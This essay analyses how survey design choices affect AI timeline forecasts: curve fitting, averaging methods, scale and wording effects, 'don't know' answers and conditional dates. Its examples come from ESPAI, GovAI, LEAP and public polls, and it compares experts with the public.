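Choosing the mean or the median can change which group appears to expect AI sooner. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey of four groups of experts, in which respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of three probabilities or ticked "never". Across all groups, the median year for a 50% probability was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The median was 2040 for people from AGI conferences and 2050 for the most-cited AI authors, but the means were 2073 and 2072, respectively.

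### Dates that nobody was asked about

If a respondent's last fixed-year answer is below 50%, her 50% date depends entirely on the fitted curve.

The median answers for FAOL in 2023 were a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three common families of curve, the gamma, Weibull and lognormal, can each match all three answers to within a percentage point, but they diverge after that. The Weibull curve reaches 50% after 142 years (2165), the gamma curve after 158 (2181) and the lognormal curve after 229 (2252). Someone who gave these three answers would have given no reason to prefer one of those dates over the others.

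AI Impacts' choice of the gamma family has little effect on its aggregate results. For this respondent, the same three curves put the chance of FAOL by 2116, 93 years after the survey, at 28%, 26% and 22%. These are the numbers that enter the average, and they differ by only a few points, so her contribution is fairly stable even though her personal 50% date is close to meaningless. Respondents who named a year for the 50% chance steady the average further, because their curves are fitted to a stated midpoint.

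The choice of curve matters much less for GovAI's 2026 date, which falls before the first year in the question. The curve must start at zero in 2018, and the average probability given for 2028 was already above 50%, so the curve has to cross 50% between those years. A different family of curves might have given 2025 or 2027, which would hardly change a 35-year gap with the researchers. An extrapolation past the last year named has no such limit, so a date like 2116 deserves much more suspicion than one like 2026.

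The reported 80% date for FAOL is an extreme example. Adamczewski gets 2843 using AI Impacts' method. No respondent in the fixed-year format considered anything after 2073, and few in the other format are likely to have had views about the twenty-ninth century.

### Which choices change the ESPAI result

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis, changing one choice at a time, which shows how much of the headline result comes from the surveyed researchers' answers and how much from the way those answers were processed.

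The choice of curve family makes little difference to the aggregate, even though many individual gamma fits are poor. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of them extremely bad. When the gamma curve can't match all three points, minimising squared errors tends to make it hit two and miss the third, though the missed point was never the 50% one. In one case a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski first replaced the squared error with a measure that penalises such misses more heavily, and then replaced the gamma family with flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. The flexible curves are his own proprietary product, but he published the fitted versions. Neither change moved the aggregate much. He finds this somewhat surprising, and suggests that enough of the fits were acceptable to outweigh the bad ones.

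The choice between the mean and the median matters more. The median version uses the middle respondent's probability in each year instead of the average. Its curve starts below the average curve and ends above it, so it looks more confident. For HLMI and FAOL taken separately, the 50% dates stay close to those AI Impacts published, but the early and late parts of the curves change a lot.

For the years 2080 and 2100, the researchers split into two large clusters, one giving full automation of labor (FAOL) a probability near 0 and the other near 1. The average crosses 50% at about that time, mainly because the two clusters are then of similar size. Many of the researchers were quite sure and disagreed with each other, but a reader who sees "a 50% chance by 2116" will probably imagine that each of them was unsure.

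Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method, and chose it partly for convenience. The median gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability in each year or the middle year at each probability. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which some specialists in combining forecasts prefer. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This method is more sensitive to extreme forecasts near 0% or 100% than the ordinary mean. If one person says 1% and another 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the 1% were 0.1%, the ordinary mean would be 5.05% and the geometric method would give 1.0%. The method doesn't work on the raw ESPAI data because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the combined result 0% or 100%. Replacing these answers with less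 extreme ones would avoid the problem, but the result would then depend heavily on the replacement values. AI Impacts' ordinary mean gives roughly what the geometric method would if the analyst treated every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%.

The biggest change comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL answers. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question, gives them equal weight and arrives at 2073:

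| Answers used | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table puts the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) at 2110, while AI Impacts' own paper gives 2116. The 80% column shows the effect of using the median. The merged forecast, which uses the median, reaches 80% seven years before the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) alone does under the mean, even though the merged forecast includes all the FAOL sceptics.

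Part of his case for merging is that it removes the temptation to report only the date one likes. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven reported at least one of the two dates: six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had earlier left the FAOL answers out of its headline, and Grace admitted in 2022 that this was "biasedly" done.

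The objection is that respondents were never asked a question to which 2073 is the answer. If a researcher thinks occupations are harder to automate than tasks, 2073 is a compromise between two different events and doesn't date either one. Adamczewski says he has moderate confidence in the merger. He replies to people who reject it on principle that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats, although their results differ by 17 years. This is a good point about consistency, but the cases aren't quite alike. The two formats describe the same event in the same words, so any difference between them must come from how people answer. HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about occupations, so some of the difference between them may reflect what people believe, and merging would hide it.

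Instead of a single date, he recommends reporting two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also wants every chart to show how widely the respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave the merged milestone less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The charts in the AI Impacts papers show a sample of individual curves and a narrow band around the average. The band is easy to misread. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, and it is narrow because there were well over a thousand respondents. A public forecast can fall well outside the band and still match what hundreds of the researchers said.

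## How wording, scales and examples move the answer

Even when the event and the year stay the same, people's answers can change with the probability scale, the options on offer and the figures printed beside the question. These features matter for a comparison between groups if they affect the public more than the experts. There is reason to expect this, because someone new to a question has to build an answer from what is on the page, rather than arriving with one after years of thought. Direct evidence is thin because survey organisers have rarely tested the same feature on both groups.

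### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of global disasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The institute also asked 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%.

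It then went back to people from the same sample with a different answer format. They first saw about ten events with known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters, in percent | Experts, in percent | Public, in percent | Public, as 1 in X |
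|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

When the format changed from percentages to odds, the public's estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. By comparison, the estimates of the experts and superforecasters, who disagreed sharply, differed only by a factor of six to eight. The public's estimate for AI extinction is about five times the superforecasters' when given in percentages, but less than 1/100,000 of theirs when given in odds. The second comparison is invalid because the superforecasters never answered in odds, but a reader who saw only the medians couldn't tell.

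The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suspected the examples, and suggested showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others an odds scale with everyday examples, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). Another expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people hear odds quoted for lotteries and percentages for elections.

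Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial test in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The institute removed the least likely examples from the list and asked again, and several respondents picked the lowest number that remained. Karger couldn't tell whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their answer depended on where the list ended, so it makes little sense to include it in the same median as an expert's 3%.

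Examples can also give respondents useful information. During the interview, Karger asked his host how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the example made her estimate higher and more accurate, though this is only one person and one question. Karger expects that examples will usually help, since few people have a sense of what a 1 in 10,000 chance means. Percentages also cause problems for low probabilities. He mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%.

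Research on communicating risk doesn't settle which scale is better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A survey respondent who makes this mistake when filling in "1 in X" would write a larger X to express a larger risk. Some psychologists have argued that people understand frequencies, such as 5 in every 100, more easily than probabilities, but *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

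Experts also have difficulty with response scales. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists estimated probabilities for patients with cancer of the oesophagus by marking a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so few labels, and when they marked several estimates on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat.

An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the switch to odds would affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but as a reader pointed out, it could still be true if superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, which would make the published risks unrecognisable. When Karger gave the interview in September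 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds version on either group.

The effect probably matters much less for AI timelines. GovAI's public respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 54%, and an odds scale is barely usable for an event that likely, because "1 in 2" is its last whole-number step before certainty. Low answers do appear in timeline surveys, though, and there the scale could have odd effects. For the respondent who gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50, the fitted Weibull curve reaches 50% after 142 years. If an odds scale led her to put the 20-year chance at 1 in 1,000 and she left the 10% unchanged, the curve would rise much more steeply between those two points and reach 50% after 72 years. Lowering her 20-year estimate would therefore bring her 50% date 70 years closer.

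### A menu of three scenarios

The LEAP question about how the panel will vote in 2030 had three descriptions of AI at the end of that year, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's pay.

In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and writes three-minute songs as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. People still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate scenario, AI handles nearly all freelance programming projects of up to five days, and cars can drive themselves anywhere. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans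 in most fields, and research that once took years takes weeks or months.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the survey's choice of scenarios. Even the slowest one assumes a lot of progress, and respondents had no option for less. Bouchard described it as AGI or nearly AGI, and would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. Her concern is anchoring, in which the first numbers or descriptions people see pull their answers towards them. Someone who expects very little from AI sees that even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher, and may conclude that their own view is eccentric. As evidence that the scenario is not slow, she later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect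 a reliable general household robot until 2032.

One of the report's authors, speaking for himself, replied in the comments that a respondent who expects less than the slow scenario can still choose it, because the question asks for the "best matching" scenario and the instructions told people to pick whichever fitted best overall. He said a longer list of scenarios would also have lowered the quality of answers by tiring respondents. Other LEAP questions ask about a wider range of outcomes, and he regards the survey as a portfolio in which no single question has to cover everything. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He conceded that the report should have kept the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

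Readers variously take the paragraph describing the slow scenario as a plateau, as something already achieved and as almost AGI, so respondents who pick it may have very different futures in mind. "Almost AGI" is too strong, because a system that fails at half of all one-day programming jobs is far below the standard that LEAP later used for AGI. But the original report described the scenario as a plateau close to current levels, which doesn't fit the robots very well.

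Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, defended the question by pointing to its results. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which he thought didn't suggest that most respondents saw the slow scenario as a high bar. Bouchard answered that the results of one version can't reveal an effect of wording. If 95% had gone to "slow", someone could equally have argued that respondents had seen through the framing. She is right about this. ESPAI's HLMI answers looked reasonable until AI Impacts compared them with the FAOL answers, and nobody has published answers to a LEAP menu with a fourth, slower option.

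A menu could also affect the two groups differently. A respondent with no idea how to divide 100% among three scenarios may give each about a third. This was one of the few LEAP questions on which the public looked faster than the experts, with an average of 26% for "rapid" against 23%. Exactly that difference would appear if seven in ten members of the public answered like the average expert and the other three split their answer evenly:

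0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 33.3% ≈ 26%.

If the question had a fourth scenario at the bottom, an even split would give "rapid" 25%, and the same calculation would put the public at 23.6%. There is no evidence that three in ten people answered this way. But on a question like this, a small lead for the public is as likely to come from people with no opinion as from people who expected rapid progress.

### Forecasting what other people will say

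A second problem with the same question led Murphy and colleagues to report 23% as the chance of rapid progress, which they later corrected to a share of the panel. Another critic, whose analysis Bouchard's post recommends, pointed out that the original report contained three versions of the question. The main text treated the answers as the probability that progress will be rapid, a footnote described them as the probability that panelists will choose "rapid", and the survey itself asked what percentage of panelists will choose it.

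The critic used an example to show how far apart the first two are. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She also thinks that the panel will say "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. She should then put the probability of a "rapid" verdict at

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

Of that 36%, 21 percentage points come from cases where the panel is right and 15 from false alarms. If she instead thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, her answer would be 28%. A respondent who answers 23% to the footnote's question gives rapid progress a probability of only 4% under the first set of assumptions and 16% under the second. Her answer is sure to match her own probability only if she is certain that the panel will be right.

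The question that people actually received, about a share of the panel, is harder still. The critic's example has a panel of 57. If progress is rapid, which has a 23% chance, 49 members will say so. If it isn't, 13 will say "rapid" anyway. The respondent has to give one number, and the best number depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the squared error, as the institute does here, she should report the mean:

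0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21.3 panelists, or 37%.

If they penalise the absolute error, she should report the median, which is 13 panelists or 23%, because that outcome is the more likely of the two. The critic got 20 panelists (35%) and 11 panelists (20%). Those results are right if 11 panelists say "rapid" in the slow case, so the 13 is probably a mistake. The correction doesn't change the point that a respondent with one set of beliefs should answer differently under different scoring rules, 37% under one and 23% under another.

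Few respondents are likely to have done these calculations. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and many people may have simply given the probability they assigned to rapid progress. One panel forecaster said in the discussion under Bouchard's post that he had misread the question as being about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The report also mixed up the versions, so other respondents probably misread the question too.

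The institute's researchers explained to the critic why they ask about other people's answers. They want to learn which groups forecast well, and they can score a forecast of a vote even if people in 2030 still disagree about how fast progress was. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Karger gave the example of a stubborn man called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's forecast of what his peers will say may still be useful, even though his own opinion is not. The researchers added that the error changes little overall because each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and the critic accepted that.

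The reply about Bob is less convincing, because one number combines a respondent's view of AI with their view of the panel. Two people might both answer 50%, one because she thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will judge it correctly, and the other because he thinks the panel votes at random. The critic suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a second question about the panel that the institute can score. This would also make groups easier to compare, because experts know the kind of people who sit on such panels, while a member of the public may have little idea how they will vote. Someone unsure about the voters will tend to give more even shares, even if they hold the same beliefs about AI as the experts.

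### Figures shown beside the question

For many LEAP questions, respondents see a historical baseline, meaning a recent value of the quantity they are about to forecast. For example, the baseline was 19% for the best score by an AI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Few members of the public would have known that figure, and without it their forecasts would have mixed beliefs about the current level with beliefs about future change. Suppose one person thinks AI already helps with 20% of working hours and expects no change, while another knows the figure is about 4% and expects it to grow fivefold. Both forecast 20%, although only the second expects progress. Baselines are useful because they remove this confusion.

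A baseline shown with a question gives people a number to start from, and if it is wrong, the error may carry into their forecasts. For the question about working hours, the institute showed a baseline of 2%, the midpoint of an estimate that economists had published and later revised. Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. The median expert had forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the baseline shown and a little over four times the revised one.

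The revised baseline would have led the same experts to say about 37% if they thought in multiples of the baseline, but their answers would have stayed the same if they thought in absolute levels. LEAP doesn't show which they did, but one result looks like thinking in multiples. For private investment in AI, respondents saw a baseline of $130 billion, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was $260 billion, exactly double. That may be a coincidence, since both are round numbers.

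Some of the background material included other people's forecasts. The institute estimated that AI used 1% of American electricity in 2024. It also listed projections that all data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, and that AI alone could reach about 10% by 2030. The median expert answered 7% for 2030. Perhaps the experts already knew these projections, or read them and found them persuasive. But when a group has just read a forecast, its agreement with that forecast is weak evidence that it reached the same view independently.

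Background figures can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. LEAP asked what percentage of weekly teaching time American schoolchildren will spend with AI tutoring tools. No official baseline existed, so the page listed related statistics, including that 75% of school students worldwide had used AI at some point and that 49% in an American survey used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly. These are shares of students, but the question was about a share of hours. The institute left the question out of its analysis because too many people had misunderstood it, and the mismatched figures may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

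The odds experiment comes closest to measuring how such figures affect the public, but its examples had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has published a comparison of LEAP forecasts with and without the baselines. The report's author told Bouchard in November 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and that results would follow. The institute could easily run one with the revised figure for working hours, by showing 2% to a random half of each group and 4.1% to the other half. If the public thinks in multiples of the baseline, its median would rise from 10% to about 20% in the half shown 4.1%. If the experts think in absolute levels, their median would stay at 18%, and the public would then expect faster adoption than the experts.

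## "Don't know", "never" and fifty-fifty

Some survey respondents have no forecast, and others have one that doesn't fit the available answers. How organisers handle these people can change a group's median even when nobody's beliefs change. This matters when comparing the public with experts because the public includes more of them. In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked 231 experts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that someone had achieved AGI, and 6% answered that they didn't know. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours that the share of the public choosing "not sure" on some AI questions reaches the high teens or low 20s in percentage terms. The Elon centre also asked experts and the public about AI's effects on human abilities, and Elon University's *Poll* reports that the public was more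 likely to have no answer.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

A respondent who gives no forecast may have no opinion because she has never thought about when machines will outdo people. She may have thought about it and be very uncertain, finding 2035 and 2100 equally believable. She may be convinced that it will never happen. Or she may refuse to answer because the question annoys her or she wants to finish the survey.

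These states need different treatment. A very uncertain person has a forecast, a cumulative probability curve that climbs slowly over many decades. A person who says "never" has a curve that stays at zero. Leaving out either of them discards a belief about AI. A person with no opinion has no curve, so leaving them out discards no such belief. A person who refuses to answer may have any curve.

Surveys often merge these states. In its August 2024 survey of Americans, Pew combined "don't know" answers given by telephone with refusals and with questions that web respondents skipped (Pew Research Center, *Questionnaire*, 2025).

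In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,122 Americans how AI compares with professionals at ten tasks today, and how it will compare a decade from now. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that "not sure" was no more common for the later date on any of the ten tasks. For creating software, 20% were unsure about today and 17% about a decade from now, and for writing TV scripts the shares were 18% and 13%. If "not sure" expressed uncertainty about the future, more people should have chosen it for the later date. Most people who chose it probably don't follow the subject, which is closer to having no opinion than to having a forecast with a wide range.

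### Same beliefs, different medians

Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same mix of beliefs about whether AGI will exist by 2050. In each group, 45 people think it 80% likely, 25 think it 10% likely and 30 have no opinion. The organisers offer "don't know" to one group and leave those answers out of the results. The other group has to give a number, and the 30 people with no opinion write 50%. The table shows both results and two other ways analysts could treat the answers.

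| What happens to the 30 people | Group median | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| They choose "don't know" and the analysts leave them out | 80% | 55% |
| They have to answer and write 50% | 50% | 53.5% |
| The analysts fill in the average of the other answers | 55% | 55% |
| The analysts count them as "never", or 0% | 10% | 38.5% |

The two groups' means are nearly equal, but the published medians, 80% and 50%, make the first group look much more confident about AGI. The means are the safer comparison here, though they also fall a long way if the analysts treat "don't know" as "never".

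The medians move so much because people in the example fall into two camps with nobody in between. If most people with an opinion had answered between 50% and 60%, the first three treatments would have given similar medians. Real opinion about AI is sometimes split like this, as it was among the researchers ESPAI surveyed about full automation of labor in 2100.

### Should a survey offer "don't know"?

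Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a no-opinion option. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into answering chose the option more often. People also chose it more often later in the questionnaire. Leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time. This suggests that some people who say they have no opinion do have one but would rather not work it out.

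*"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (Luskin and Bullock, 2011) reached a less hopeful conclusion from two survey experiments on political knowledge, which discouraged some respondents from saying "don't know". On multiple-choice questions, correct answers rose a lot, but mostly because of lucky guesses. On open-ended questions, the gain was real but small.

An AI forecast falls somewhere between an opinion and a fact. Nobody can look up the date of HLMI, but estimating it sensibly takes more knowledge than saying whether you like the idea. I expect that pressing people who have never thought about it to answer would produce mainly guesses. I am reasoning by analogy here, since neither study asked for forecasts.

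Leaving out unsure respondents also skews the results, because they differ from other respondents. In YouGov's question about creating software a decade from now, 19% of people with household incomes under $50,000 were unsure, against 9% of those with $100,000 or more. In the richer group, 61% thought AI would be better than professionals, against 40% of the poorer group. Dropping the unsure therefore gives richer people more weight and makes the public look slightly more confident in AI.

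### The 54% that nobody chose

GovAI offered "I don't know" when it asked Americans to forecast HLMI in 2018. According to *Appendix B*, which reproduces the questionnaire, 12.9% of respondents chose it for the ten-year forecast, 14.2% for 20 years and 15.5% for 50 years. These shares are similar to those for the survey's attitude questions, where 12% didn't know whether they supported developing HLMI and 18% didn't know whether it would be good for humanity. Yet GovAI's summary of the forecasts counts all 2,000 respondents for every year.

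GovAI's *Appendix A* explains the difference. Unless they noted otherwise, the analysts replaced each "don't know" or skipped question with the average of the other answers. This affects the survey's best-known median, the 54% for the ten-year question. Respondents chose among seven bands, which GovAI converted into single numbers, such as 50% for the band from 40% to 60% and 70% for the next one up. None of the seven numbers is 54%, but the average of the ten-year answers is 54.1%, which the analysts would have entered for the 257 people who gave no forecast. When all 2,000 values are in order, those 257 fill places 949 to 1,205, which include the middle of the list. So the published median is almost certainly a value the analysts filled in.

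Other treatments of the same 257 people give these medians:

| Treatment of people without a forecast | Median chance of HLMI by 2028 |
|---|---|
| Fill in the average, as GovAI did | 54% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them all as "very unlikely" | 50% |
| Count them all as "very likely" | 70% |

The 50% date of 2026 is more robust, because GovAI calculated it from averages, and replacing missing answers with the average doesn't change the average. Even if everyone without a forecast had thought HLMI very unlikely, the average answer would have been about 47% for 2028 and 61% for 2038, which puts the 50% date at around 2030. That is still three decades before the researchers' date, so "don't know" answers can't explain the gap.

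### When 50% means "no idea"

People with no opinion don't always tick "don't know", even when they can. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, argued that people sometimes write 50 on a probability scale because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning they can't say. To deal with vague numbers, Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using each person's answers to many probability questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, for example, her 50 could stand for anything from 25% to 75%.

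The effect on a comparison depends on how likely people think the milestone is. Suppose all the experts, and everyone in the public with an opinion, give it a 10% chance, while the remaining fifth of the public writes 50% for "no idea". The public's average becomes 18%, so the public seems to expect faster progress than the experts. If that shared estimate is 90% instead, the public's average becomes 82% and the public seems to expect slower progress.

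GovAI's seven bands made it easy to answer this way, because the middle one was labelled "equally likely as unlikely". About 20% of respondents chose it for the ten-year forecast, 17% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years. Someone who chose it to mean "no idea" would have little reason to switch for a later date, so the fall suggests that many people meant what they ticked. Only 198 people chose it for the 50-year forecast, so at most that many can have chosen it all three times.

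If none of those 198 had an opinion, and the analysts excluded them along with everyone who chose "don't know", the ten-year median would rise from 50% to 70%. The true median for people with an opinion is therefore hard to narrow beyond a range of 40% to 80%, which is much less precise than 54% looks.

### "Never" in recent polls

GovAI didn't offer "never" as an answer. The closest option was a chance below 5% within 50 years, which 2% chose. In a Swedish survey six years later, 72% said that AI would not lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports these answers as "never". The milestone is harder than GovAI's, and the paper suggests that asking about jobs made people more sceptical, as it seems to have done with the researchers in ESPAI. The answer format probably contributed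 too.

Respondents had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no "don't know" option. Someone who put the chance at 40% would reasonably choose "will not", as would someone certain it was impossible. "Will not" was also the quicker choice for anyone without an opinion, because "will" brought up a second question about timing. This effect is limited, since 83% of the sample said AI would lead to major medical breakthroughs and went on to the timing question.

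The Swedish results depend heavily on whether sceptics are counted. Fors Connolly and colleagues include them because they treat "never" as a view about timing rather than missing data. The median answer is then "never". Among the 28% who expected such machines, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Compared with the 2116 that ESPAI's researchers gave for full automation of labor, the Swedish public's forecast appears about eighty years earlier without the sceptics and later with them.

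In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults when companies would develop "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. The possible answers included "never" and "not sure". *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that very few people expected expert-level AI never to arrive, yet 15% said that something would prevent it, and 23% said so of superhuman AI. Either some of these people gave a date anyway, or they expected prevention to be temporary. The number of sceptics in a poll depends on whether the organisers offer a reason why the milestone might not arrive.

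The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that a majority in the same poll expected expert-level AI imminently, citing 49% who expected it within two years. That is less than half of everyone polled, but it would be a majority of those who gave a date if more than 2% were unsure. This is very likely, since 10% were unsure whether anyone would develop expert-level AI at all.

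Another poll, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), found that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. The other 79% could include people who expect it later, people who think it will never happen and people who don't know, and the headline figure doesn't separate them. But "don't know" answers can't account for most of the gap between 21% and 49%. If a quarter of the sample had no opinion, excluding them would raise the figure to 28%. Raising it to 49% would require 57% of the sample to have no opinion. The definition and the date in the question must matter more.

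The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more sensitive because 46% of respondents, close to half, thought that AGI already existed or would within two years. If as few as one in ten had no opinion and the analysts left them out, the median answer would move from "three to five years" to "within two years".

### Dates that depend on a condition

LEAP's 2050 date for AGI also leaves out the sceptics, though in a different way. It is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI without mentioning this condition.

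To remove the condition, one multiplies each conditional probability by the chance that the event happens at all:

P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, if before 2100).

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057.

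The seven-year shift is modest, but its size depends on how likely a group thinks AGI is before 2100. A more sceptical group might give AGI only a 60% chance by then, with conditional dates of 2034, 2045 and 2060, each five years earlier than the experts'. Its headline date would be 2045, so it would appear to expect AGI sooner. But its unconditional probability would reach 50% only when its conditional probability reached 83%, around 2073, sixteen years after the experts'. A group that gave AGI less than a 50% chance would have no unconditional 50% date this century, however early its conditional dates were. The superforecasters' conditional median date was 2047, three years before the experts', and both groups gave AGI an 80% chance, so the condition probably doesn't change their order.

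The figure of 2057 is only approximate, and not just because of the straight line. The 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle of one ranking needn't be in the middle of the other. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 30% that the panel will agree before 2100, and conditional chances of 90%, 50% and 20% that it will do so by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The median of their actual forecasts depends on who gave which answer:

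| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 95% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| By 2050, if before 2100 (first case) | 50% | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| By 2050, without the condition (first case) | 47.5% | 16% | 27% | 27% |
| By 2050, if before 2100 (second case) | 50% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| By 2050, without the condition (second case) | 47.5% | 72% | 6% | 47.5% |

The published medians would be the same in both cases, even though the typical expert gives AGI a 27% chance by 2050 in one and nearly an even chance in the other. The institute could avoid this by multiplying each panelist's two answers together before taking the median.

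## Payment, effort and sincerity

Someone who tells a pollster that AI will never do a doctor's job faces no penalty if she is wrong. She may believe it, or she may mean that she dislikes the idea or trusts her own doctor, and the pollster records the same answer in each case. Experts can have other motives. A researcher who has warned about fast progress for years, or who owns shares in an AI company, can give a forecast that suits his position without penalty.

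These motives may distort a comparison because there is no reason to expect them to push both groups' answers the same way. Even within one group the direction is hard to guess, since alarm about AI might lead one person to name an early date while dislike of it might lead another to answer "never". The best evidence on how answers change when people are paid for accuracy comes from questions about American politics, where researchers can look up the right answer.

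### Partisan answers to factual questions

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans in 2004 and 2008 for figures such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president both times, so Republicans had a motive to make conditions look good and Democrats had a motive to make them look bad. The researchers measured bias as the share of answers with errors that favored the respondent's party minus the share with errors in the other direction. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among respondents randomly assigned to receive one or two dollars for each correct answer, the bias was 6.1 points.

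The money gave people no new information, and the time limits left little chance to look anything up, so nearly half of the bias came from how people answered rather than what they knew. In 2008 the researchers also tried a free alternative, a message partly in red type that asked a third group to be as accurate as possible. The bias was 3.4 points in that group, 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 among people who got neither the message nor the money. The samples were too small to rank the two treatments, but any organiser of an AI survey could afford the message.

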